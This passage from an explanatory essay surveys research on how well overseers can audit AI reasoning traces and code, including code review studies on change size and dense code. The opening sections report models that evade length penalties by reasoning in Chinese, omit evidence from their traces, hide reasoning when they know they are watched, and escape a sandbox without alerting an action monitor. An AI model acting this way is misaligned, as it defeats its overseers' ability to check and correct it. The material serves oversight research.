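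They also chose hard problems, on the grounds that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve them. That makes hidden reasoning less likely but doesn't rule it out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases in which the model needed its trace to reach the answer but the monitor still couldn't identify a key influence. For instance, a model might need to write out a calculation but not its reason for choosing it.

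### Compressed and odd language

A model under pressure to be brief might also develop a private shorthand, since a length penalty doesn't reward grammar. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only for correctness, its solutions became largely unintelligible even without pressure to be short.

So far there is little sign of this in ordinary traces. Emmons and colleagues scored the legibility and coverage of traces from five 2025 models answering hard science, maths and puzzle questions. Qwen3 235B had the lowest averages, at 97.3% of full marks for legibility and 95.3% for coverage. No trace got less than 2 out of 4 for legibility. The least legible traces lost marks for being "repetitive and circular" or convoluted, and the rater found no coded language. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese when the user had written in another language. The gaps in coverage were more worrying,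 since some GPT-OSS 120B traces never mentioned the solution the model then gave.

Penalties can still change the language of a trace. In MacDermott and colleagues' experiment with a word limit, models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word counter would presumably have counted a long passage as a few words. A monitor that reads Chinese could still follow the reasoning, but a person who doesn't could not. The shortened traces that Lewis-Lim and colleagues quote are in plain English, but the model had omitted or reframed the evidence, which a legibility score would not have detected.

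### How monitorable the newest models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models have needed to write in order to reason. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's results, describes tests in which models had to solve maths problems without written working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. In the formula above, only the model's need for a written step protects that step from the length penalty, so a model that can solve 40-minute problems silently can drop far more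 of its trace without losing accuracy.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that frontier models were poor at this, which it considered reassuring. AISI has since found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, so long traces give an overseer some protection. AISI tested models only under explicit instruction and has no figures on how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

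OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control, while better pretraining and some architecture changes improve silent reasoning. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. Neither ability is a direct measure of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control and test.

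Astra's monitorability also decreased on OpenAI's standard tests, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in the blog post *astra is hard to monitor*. The news site The Stack reports that the documentation also describes Astra writing "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs" (CoTs are chains of thought). Astra can make its chains of thought less revealing when it knows it is being monitored or is told to evade monitoring. The shorter reasoning and the missing evidence occur together, but that doesn't show that a length penalty caused either.

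Monitoring models' actions instead of what they write is not a reliable fallback. AISI had models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

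## What code review research says about brevity

In a *code review*, someone other than the author audits a proposed change to a program before it joins the shared code. A change can be short because it does little, which leaves the reviewer little to check, or because it packs several operations into each line. Rewriting 700 lines as 100 dense ones doesn't necessarily give the reviewer less to check.

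### The 400-line rule

SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, advises reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The advice comes from a study at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents spent ten months reviewing every change to a teleconferencing product. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives SmartBear's account of the results, which cover 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. The developers used SmartBear's own tool, which recorded the number of lines, hours and defects.

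Reviewers logged far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review exceeded 200 lines. They also logged fewer when they read faster. SmartBear puts the limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, or seven to nine seconds a line, and concludes that a reviewer who reads more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

SmartBear treats defects per line as a measure of how well people reviewed. But

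defects found per line = defects present per line × share of defects found,

and nobody knew how many defects were present. Suppose a change has 100 lines of new code with five defects, and the reviewer finds four, which is 40 per thousand lines. If the author had also moved 900 sound lines from one file to another, the same reviewer finding the same four defects would score only 4 per thousand. Large changes often contain material like this, so the density of logged defects could fall even if reviewers were just as thorough.

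The result for reading speed has a similar weakness, because the developers chose their own speed and may have read simple code faster. SmartBear also recommends stopping after an hour, but it gets that figure mainly by combining the other two, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. If 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, the average review had 1,280 lines, over three times the recommended maximum. Either Cisco's developers often exceeded the limit or a few reviews were enormous.

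In about 15% of the reviews, the author had written notes for the reviewers beforehand, and the reviewers found almost no defects. Writing the notes might have led authors to find their own mistakes first, or reading them might have led reviewers to check only what the notes mentioned. SmartBear examined 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers argued with the notes and thought about other parts of the code. That is some evidence that the reviewers were still paying attention, but counting the defects found later would have been a more direct test. An AI system's explanation of its own work raises the same question of whether it reduces mistakes or narrows what readers check. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers became more confident after longer explanations without judging answers any better.

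### Small changes at Microsoft and Google

Bosu, Greiler and Bird (2015), in *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, studied 1.5 million comments from 190,050 reviews at Microsoft. They asked seven developers which comments had been useful, then built a program to classify the rest, based mainly on whether the code's author later changed a line within one line of the comment. The program misclassified about one comment in six. It classified about 65% of all comments as useful, and that share was lower for changes that involved more files. Bosu and colleagues suggest that reviewers skim large changes and so raise false alarms and ask more questions.

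This measure covers only what reviewers wrote, so a reviewer who misses every defect and writes nothing has no effect on it. It also counts most questions about how the code works as not useful, because they don't help the author. But for an overseer, asking such a question may be the best way to fill a gap.

When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, compared with 65% to 71% for people who had reviewed it before. The share levelled off after about five reviews. Someone auditing a new AI-generated argument is usually in the position of a first-time reviewer, however short the argument is.

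*Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined nine million code changes at Google and found that most were very small. The median change affected 24 lines, and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files. Developers typically waited less than an hour for a first response to a small change and about five hours for a very large one. Larger changes drew more comments, up to an average of 12.5 for changes of around 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines.

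Those figures show that small changes get quicker reviews, but not whether reviewers catch a larger share of the defects, because Sadowski and colleagues had no count of the defects that reviewers missed. According to an early employee, Google introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find defects. All 44 developers who answered a survey agreed that code review was valuable, but only two said that comments on their latest change had found a bug.

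### Planted defects

Researchers who plant the defects themselves can measure what reviewers miss. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (2019), Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 developers, nearly all professionals, review three changes to an open-source program. One change was small and contained three defects. The other two were roughly ten times as large and contained nine and ten defects.

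| | Small change | Large changes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defects found | 59% | 35% |
| Defects found per hour | 15.7 | 9.5 |
| Average time spent on a change | 8.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Share of swapped arguments found | 76% | 35% |

The last row is the fairest comparison because it covers the same type of mistake in the small and large changes. The planted defect passes a function's arguments in the wrong order, such as giving the destination first to a file-copying function that expects the source first. Reviewers found this mistake more than twice as often in the small change, so the overall difference can't be due only to the small change's other defects being easier to find.

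Haste could explain much of it. In their first large review, people spent about three and a half times as long on ten times as much code, so each line got roughly a third of the time. Under the step-error model's formula for dividing a fixed amount of time, that would lower a detection rate of 76% to about 40%. But time per line can't be the full explanation either, because people spent almost a third less time on the second large review than on the first and still found the swapped arguments about as often (36% of the time, compared with 34%).

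Reviewers always saw the small change first, when they were freshest. Baum and colleagues doubt that tiredness mattered much, because the results of the two large reviews were so similar. They also tested whether large changes overload *working memory*, the short-term memory people use while combining pieces of information. If so, people with less working memory should have lost more accuracy on the large changes, but the study found no significant sign of this. Reviewers may instead have put less effort into each part of the large changes.

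Reviewers with more working memory tended to find more *delocalised* defects (a correlation of 0.24), but there was almost no relationship for other defects. A delocalised defect is one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from several places, such as a function call in one file and the function's definition in another. An argument has the same problem when it uses a word in a sense that its author defined ten pages earlier. Shortening the argument helps if it brings the definition closer to where the word is used.

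Baum and colleagues tried to get that benefit without removing anything, by changing the order in which reviewers saw the parts of a change. They predicted that people would review more efficiently if related parts were close together and information came before it was needed. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the orders expected to be better and 7.0 with the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experiment had fewer participants than planned. About half of the people who finished thought the change in the worse order was more complicated, and a quarter thought the opposite.

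### Splitting one change into two

A large change is often a bundle of smaller ones, which the author can submit separately. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase et al., 2018) tested whether this helps, using about 100 lines of changes to a simple computer game. The changes gave an enemy new behaviour and reorganised some existing code. Fourteen people reviewed everything together, and another fourteen reviewed the same code as two separate changes. The code contained three planted defects.

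| | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 chances | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined change objected that only one class used a certain method, although other classes used it too. Splitting the change seems to have reduced false alarms without helping reviewers catch more flaws, but this conclusion is tentative because there were only seven false alarms in total. The combined change was also small, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if someone split 2,000 lines into twenty parts.

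Reviewers of the split change took a median of 375 seconds to get from the first defect to the second, compared with 222 for reviewers of the unsplit change. The difference could be chance, but di Biase and colleagues suspect that people lost time closing one change and working out what the next was about.

Splitting a change can also hide a mistake in how the parts work together. Suppose one part makes a function return distances in metres instead of feet, and another adds a speed calculation that still expects feet. Each part looks correct on its own. Sending them to different reviewers would make this worse, because nobody would see both. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges who each saw one step had the same trouble noticing that something was missing between the steps.

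### One line or seven

Density is a separate matter from the size of a change. Suppose a shop gives each customer a voucher for $10 off one order of more than $50. A programmer writes this line, which runs once for each order:

`if (uses++ < 1 && total > 50) total -= 10;`

Here `uses` starts at 0 and counts how often the customer has used the voucher, `total` is the price of the order, and `&&` means "and". The expression `uses++` gives the current value of `uses` and then adds 1 to it. The same instructions can take up seven lines:

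```
boolean unused = uses < 1;
uses = uses + 1;
if (unused) {
    if (total > 50) {
        total = total - 10;
    }
}
```

Both versions contain the same mistake. If a customer places a $40 order and then an $80 order, the first is too small for the discount but still raises `uses` to 1. The second order then gets no discount either, because the program treats the voucher as used. In the long version, a reader can see that the second line adds 1 before the program checks the price. In the short version, the reader has to know what `++` does and remember that it happens even when the rest of the condition is false.

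The programmer can fix the short version by swapping the two conditions:

`if (total > 50 && uses++ < 1) total -= 10;`

This works because `&&` skips its right side when its left side is false, so a small order no longer affects the count. The correct and faulty lines are the same length and contain the same symbols. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know a rule that isn't written in either line.

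Rules about lines per hour don't account for density. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would spend 9 seconds on the short version and 63 on the long one, though both do the same thing. Packing code into fewer lines would bring a change under SmartBear's limit but leave the reviewer less time for each operation.

### Small patterns that people misread

Researchers call a small piece of code an *atom of confusion* if people misread it more often than a longer or plainer equivalent. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for candidate patterns in code already known to be confusing, mostly from a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. They asked 73 people to work out what short snippets would print, with and without each pattern, and found that 15 of the 19 patterns caused significantly more mistakes. In a second experiment,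 43 people also made more mistakes on larger programs that contained the patterns.

Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the snippet experiment in another language with 132 computer science students. Altogether, 37% of answers were wrong when the snippet contained one of the 14 patterns they tested, compared with 13% when it didn't. These are their results for patterns in which the confusing version leaves something out or does several things at once:

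| Confusing version | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with the plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| `&&` or "or" decides whether a later operation runs | 22 of 27 (81%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |
| Converting one type of number into another | 13 of 23 (57%) | 1 of 19 (5%) |
| `x++` inside a larger expression | 17 of 31 (55%) | 3 of 35 (9%) |
| `++x` inside a larger expression | 17 of 34 (50%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |
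| No curly braces around a block | 13 of 32 (41%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| No parentheses to show the order of operations | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 32 (3%) |
| `? :` instead of "if" and "else" | 6 of 29 (21%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |

The differences in the last two rows weren't statistically significant. Langhout and Aniche report odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. The odds ratio in the first row is 11, but the students were just under three times as likely to get the confusing version wrong.

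Most of the students who gave their year of study were in their first year, so experienced programmers would probably do better. The snippets were also tiny, purposeless programs with variables called V1 and V2. This helps isolate the effect of the pattern, but it removes context that a reviewer might use to work out what the code should do.

A longer version can even take less time to read. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Seeing confusion through a new lens* found that people spent 38.6% less time on the relevant part of the code when a few extra symbols made the order of operations clear. They also needed 28% fewer attempts to get the right answer. With the less clear version, their eyes went back along the line 47.3% more often. In the audit formula, those symbols slightly increased the reading term but saved more time by removing a gap.

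Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020), in *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, listened to 14 programmers work through code snippets and found that some reached the right answer without understanding the code, while others understood it but got the answer wrong. Some didn't know a pattern, some thought it meant something else, and some weren't paying enough attention. Expanding code such as `uses++` helps a reader who doesn't know what it does more than one who knows but overlooked it.

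### When the shorter version is as good or better

Some of the patterns in the Java experiment make code longer. One stores a fixed value in a variable instead of using the value directly. Nobody got either version wrong, but ten people found the longer one more confusing and only one person preferred it. Another pattern adds lines that have no effect on the result. People made almost no mistakes with either version, but 23 of 43 found the longer one more confusing, and nobody found the shorter one more confusing. These results are for snippets of a few lines. Useless lines could do more harm in a long program, where the reader has to work out that they are useless.

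Adding explicit detail can also make code harder to read. In one snippet, the plainer version put extra parentheses around a negation, and some students complained that the line looked cluttered. Everyone who preferred the version without parentheses was responding to that snippet. Parentheses help when a reader might otherwise get the order of operations wrong, but here the order was already clear.

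A third example is reusing one variable for two purposes, which saves a variable but seems likely to confuse people. Students gave wrong answers to 48% of these snippets and 56% of the versions with separate variables, a difference small enough to be chance. In the survey, many people found both versions confusing, which suggests that the rest of the program caused the difficulty.

People don't reliably prefer the version they will read correctly. In Java, a number that starts with a zero is in base 8, so `013` means 11. Students misread snippets with this notation 80% of the time, compared with 45% for a longer alternative, yet more of them called the alternative confusing. The short form looks familiar, and a reader who takes `013` for thirteen has no reason to feel confused. An overseer who asks for more detail only where an argument seems unclear could miss such mistakes.

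Layout can matter as much as length. When a snippet had neither indentation nor curly braces to show which lines belonged together, 17 of 33 answers were wrong, compared with 2 of 33 when the braces remained and only the indentation was missing or misleading. Someone trying to shorten the code might see either signal as padding, but the reader needs at least one that is reliable.

### Short and descriptive names

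Programmers can also save space by shortening variable names, but this can make defects slower to find. In a 2017 experiment, Johannes Hofmeister and colleagues asked 72 professional programmers to find defects in code whose names were single letters, abbreviations or whole words. The programmers worked about 19% faster with whole words, even though short names are easier to hold in memory. Abbreviations were not significantly better than single letters, despite being longer, so the benefit seems to come from the names' meaning rather than their length.

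In the voucher example, single letters would give

`if (u++ < 1 && t > 50) t -= 10;`

A reader can still work out what this line does, but can't tell that it is wrong without knowing that `u` counts uses of a voucher. The code doesn't do what it is meant to do, and the names were the only part of the line that hinted at its purpose. A reader of a proof has a similar problem when the writer introduces a set called S without explaining what it is for.

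### From misreading to defects

If people misread dense code, programs with more of it might have more defects. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) searched 14 popular C and C++ projects and found one of the 15 confirmed confusing patterns every 23 lines on average. The patterns were strongly correlated with changes that fixed bugs, and projects with more of them had higher rates of security vulnerabilities.

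*Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* later examined 76,610 proposed changes to six Java projects and found no relation between the patterns and the fixing of defects. Programmers seemed to remove some patterns more often when they fixed a defect, but the removals had not contributed to the fix. For example, someone who rewrites a faulty line may incidentally remove a `? :`. Such incidental removals could also have produced some of the correlation in the C projects.

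The two results may also differ because of the languages and projects. In any case, a pattern can slow down a reviewer without causing a defect. Programmers test their code and may correct a misreading as soon as the program behaves unexpectedly, but readers of a written argument usually get no such warning.

### AI-written changes that are too large to read

These studies cover code that people wrote at a pace reviewers could roughly keep up with. Suppose an AI agent rewrites a 500,000-line program in another language. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 1,250 hours, or about 31 working weeks, to read the result. Google's developers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week on reviews, and at that rate one of them would take seven and a half years. Dividing the rewrite into 2,500 changes of 200 lines might improve each review, but it wouldn't reduce the total reading time.

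Tests can do much of the checking because the old program shows what the new one should do. A team can run both on the same inputs and investigate wherever the results differ. People then need to read only the code behind those differences and any parts where an undetected mistake would be especially harmful, so how much they read no longer depends on how much code there is.

However, tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. The faulty voucher code would pass a test with either a single $80 order or a single $40 order. The mistake shows up only if the same customer places both orders in the right sequence. Comparing the new program with the old one also can't reveal a mistake that both contain.

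If an AI system also writes the tests, somebody has to audit them, because some may check nothing, like those planted in Philipp's trials. A reviewer with limited time might therefore learn more from reading the tests than from reading as many lines of the program. Similarly, people checking a Lean proof read the statement and leave the steps to the machine.

People can miss a program's mistakes even when they can run it. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment could run their own tests, but they still accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained on predicted human approval.

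A small change to AI-written code isn't necessarily safe. A reviewer who gives each change attention in proportion to its length would barely look at a bug of a few characters, like the ones *Neural Interactive Proofs* planted in code.

### From code to arguments

Arguments and code are hard to review for some of the same reasons. Readers miss mistakes when they have too little time per line, and they have trouble checking connections between distant parts. An author can help by putting a definition next to the step that uses it, or by stating which of two similar conditions a step relies on. Like clarifying parentheses in code, this adds a little text but spares the reader from remembering a rule or searching for it.

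It is less clear how far the experiments on density apply to written arguments. The two versions of a snippet always do exactly the same thing, so researchers can vary the length without changing anything else. In prose, a longer version may not mean the same thing as the shorter one. If a writer expands "the policy worked" into three sentences about falling prices, the longer text makes more specific claims, some of which may be false. A reader who finds a mistake in the long version can't be sure the short one contained it.

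Running a program lets a reviewer check its behaviour without following its logic. Some arguments can be partly checked in the same way. If someone claims that a formula holds for every whole number, a reader can try it on the first hundred, which may turn up a counterexample but can't prove the claim. Claims about why a war began or whether a new law would reduce crime usually can't be tested this way.

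Tests also check a program's results, whereas an auditor often has to check an argument's reasoning. A program that gives the right result for every input is correct, even if the programmer misunderstood why it works. But an argument that reaches a true conclusion through a step that doesn't follow gives the reader no good reason to believe that conclusion. Anyone relying on the argument therefore has to check its steps, though someone who needs only the conclusion may be satisfied with checking it directly.
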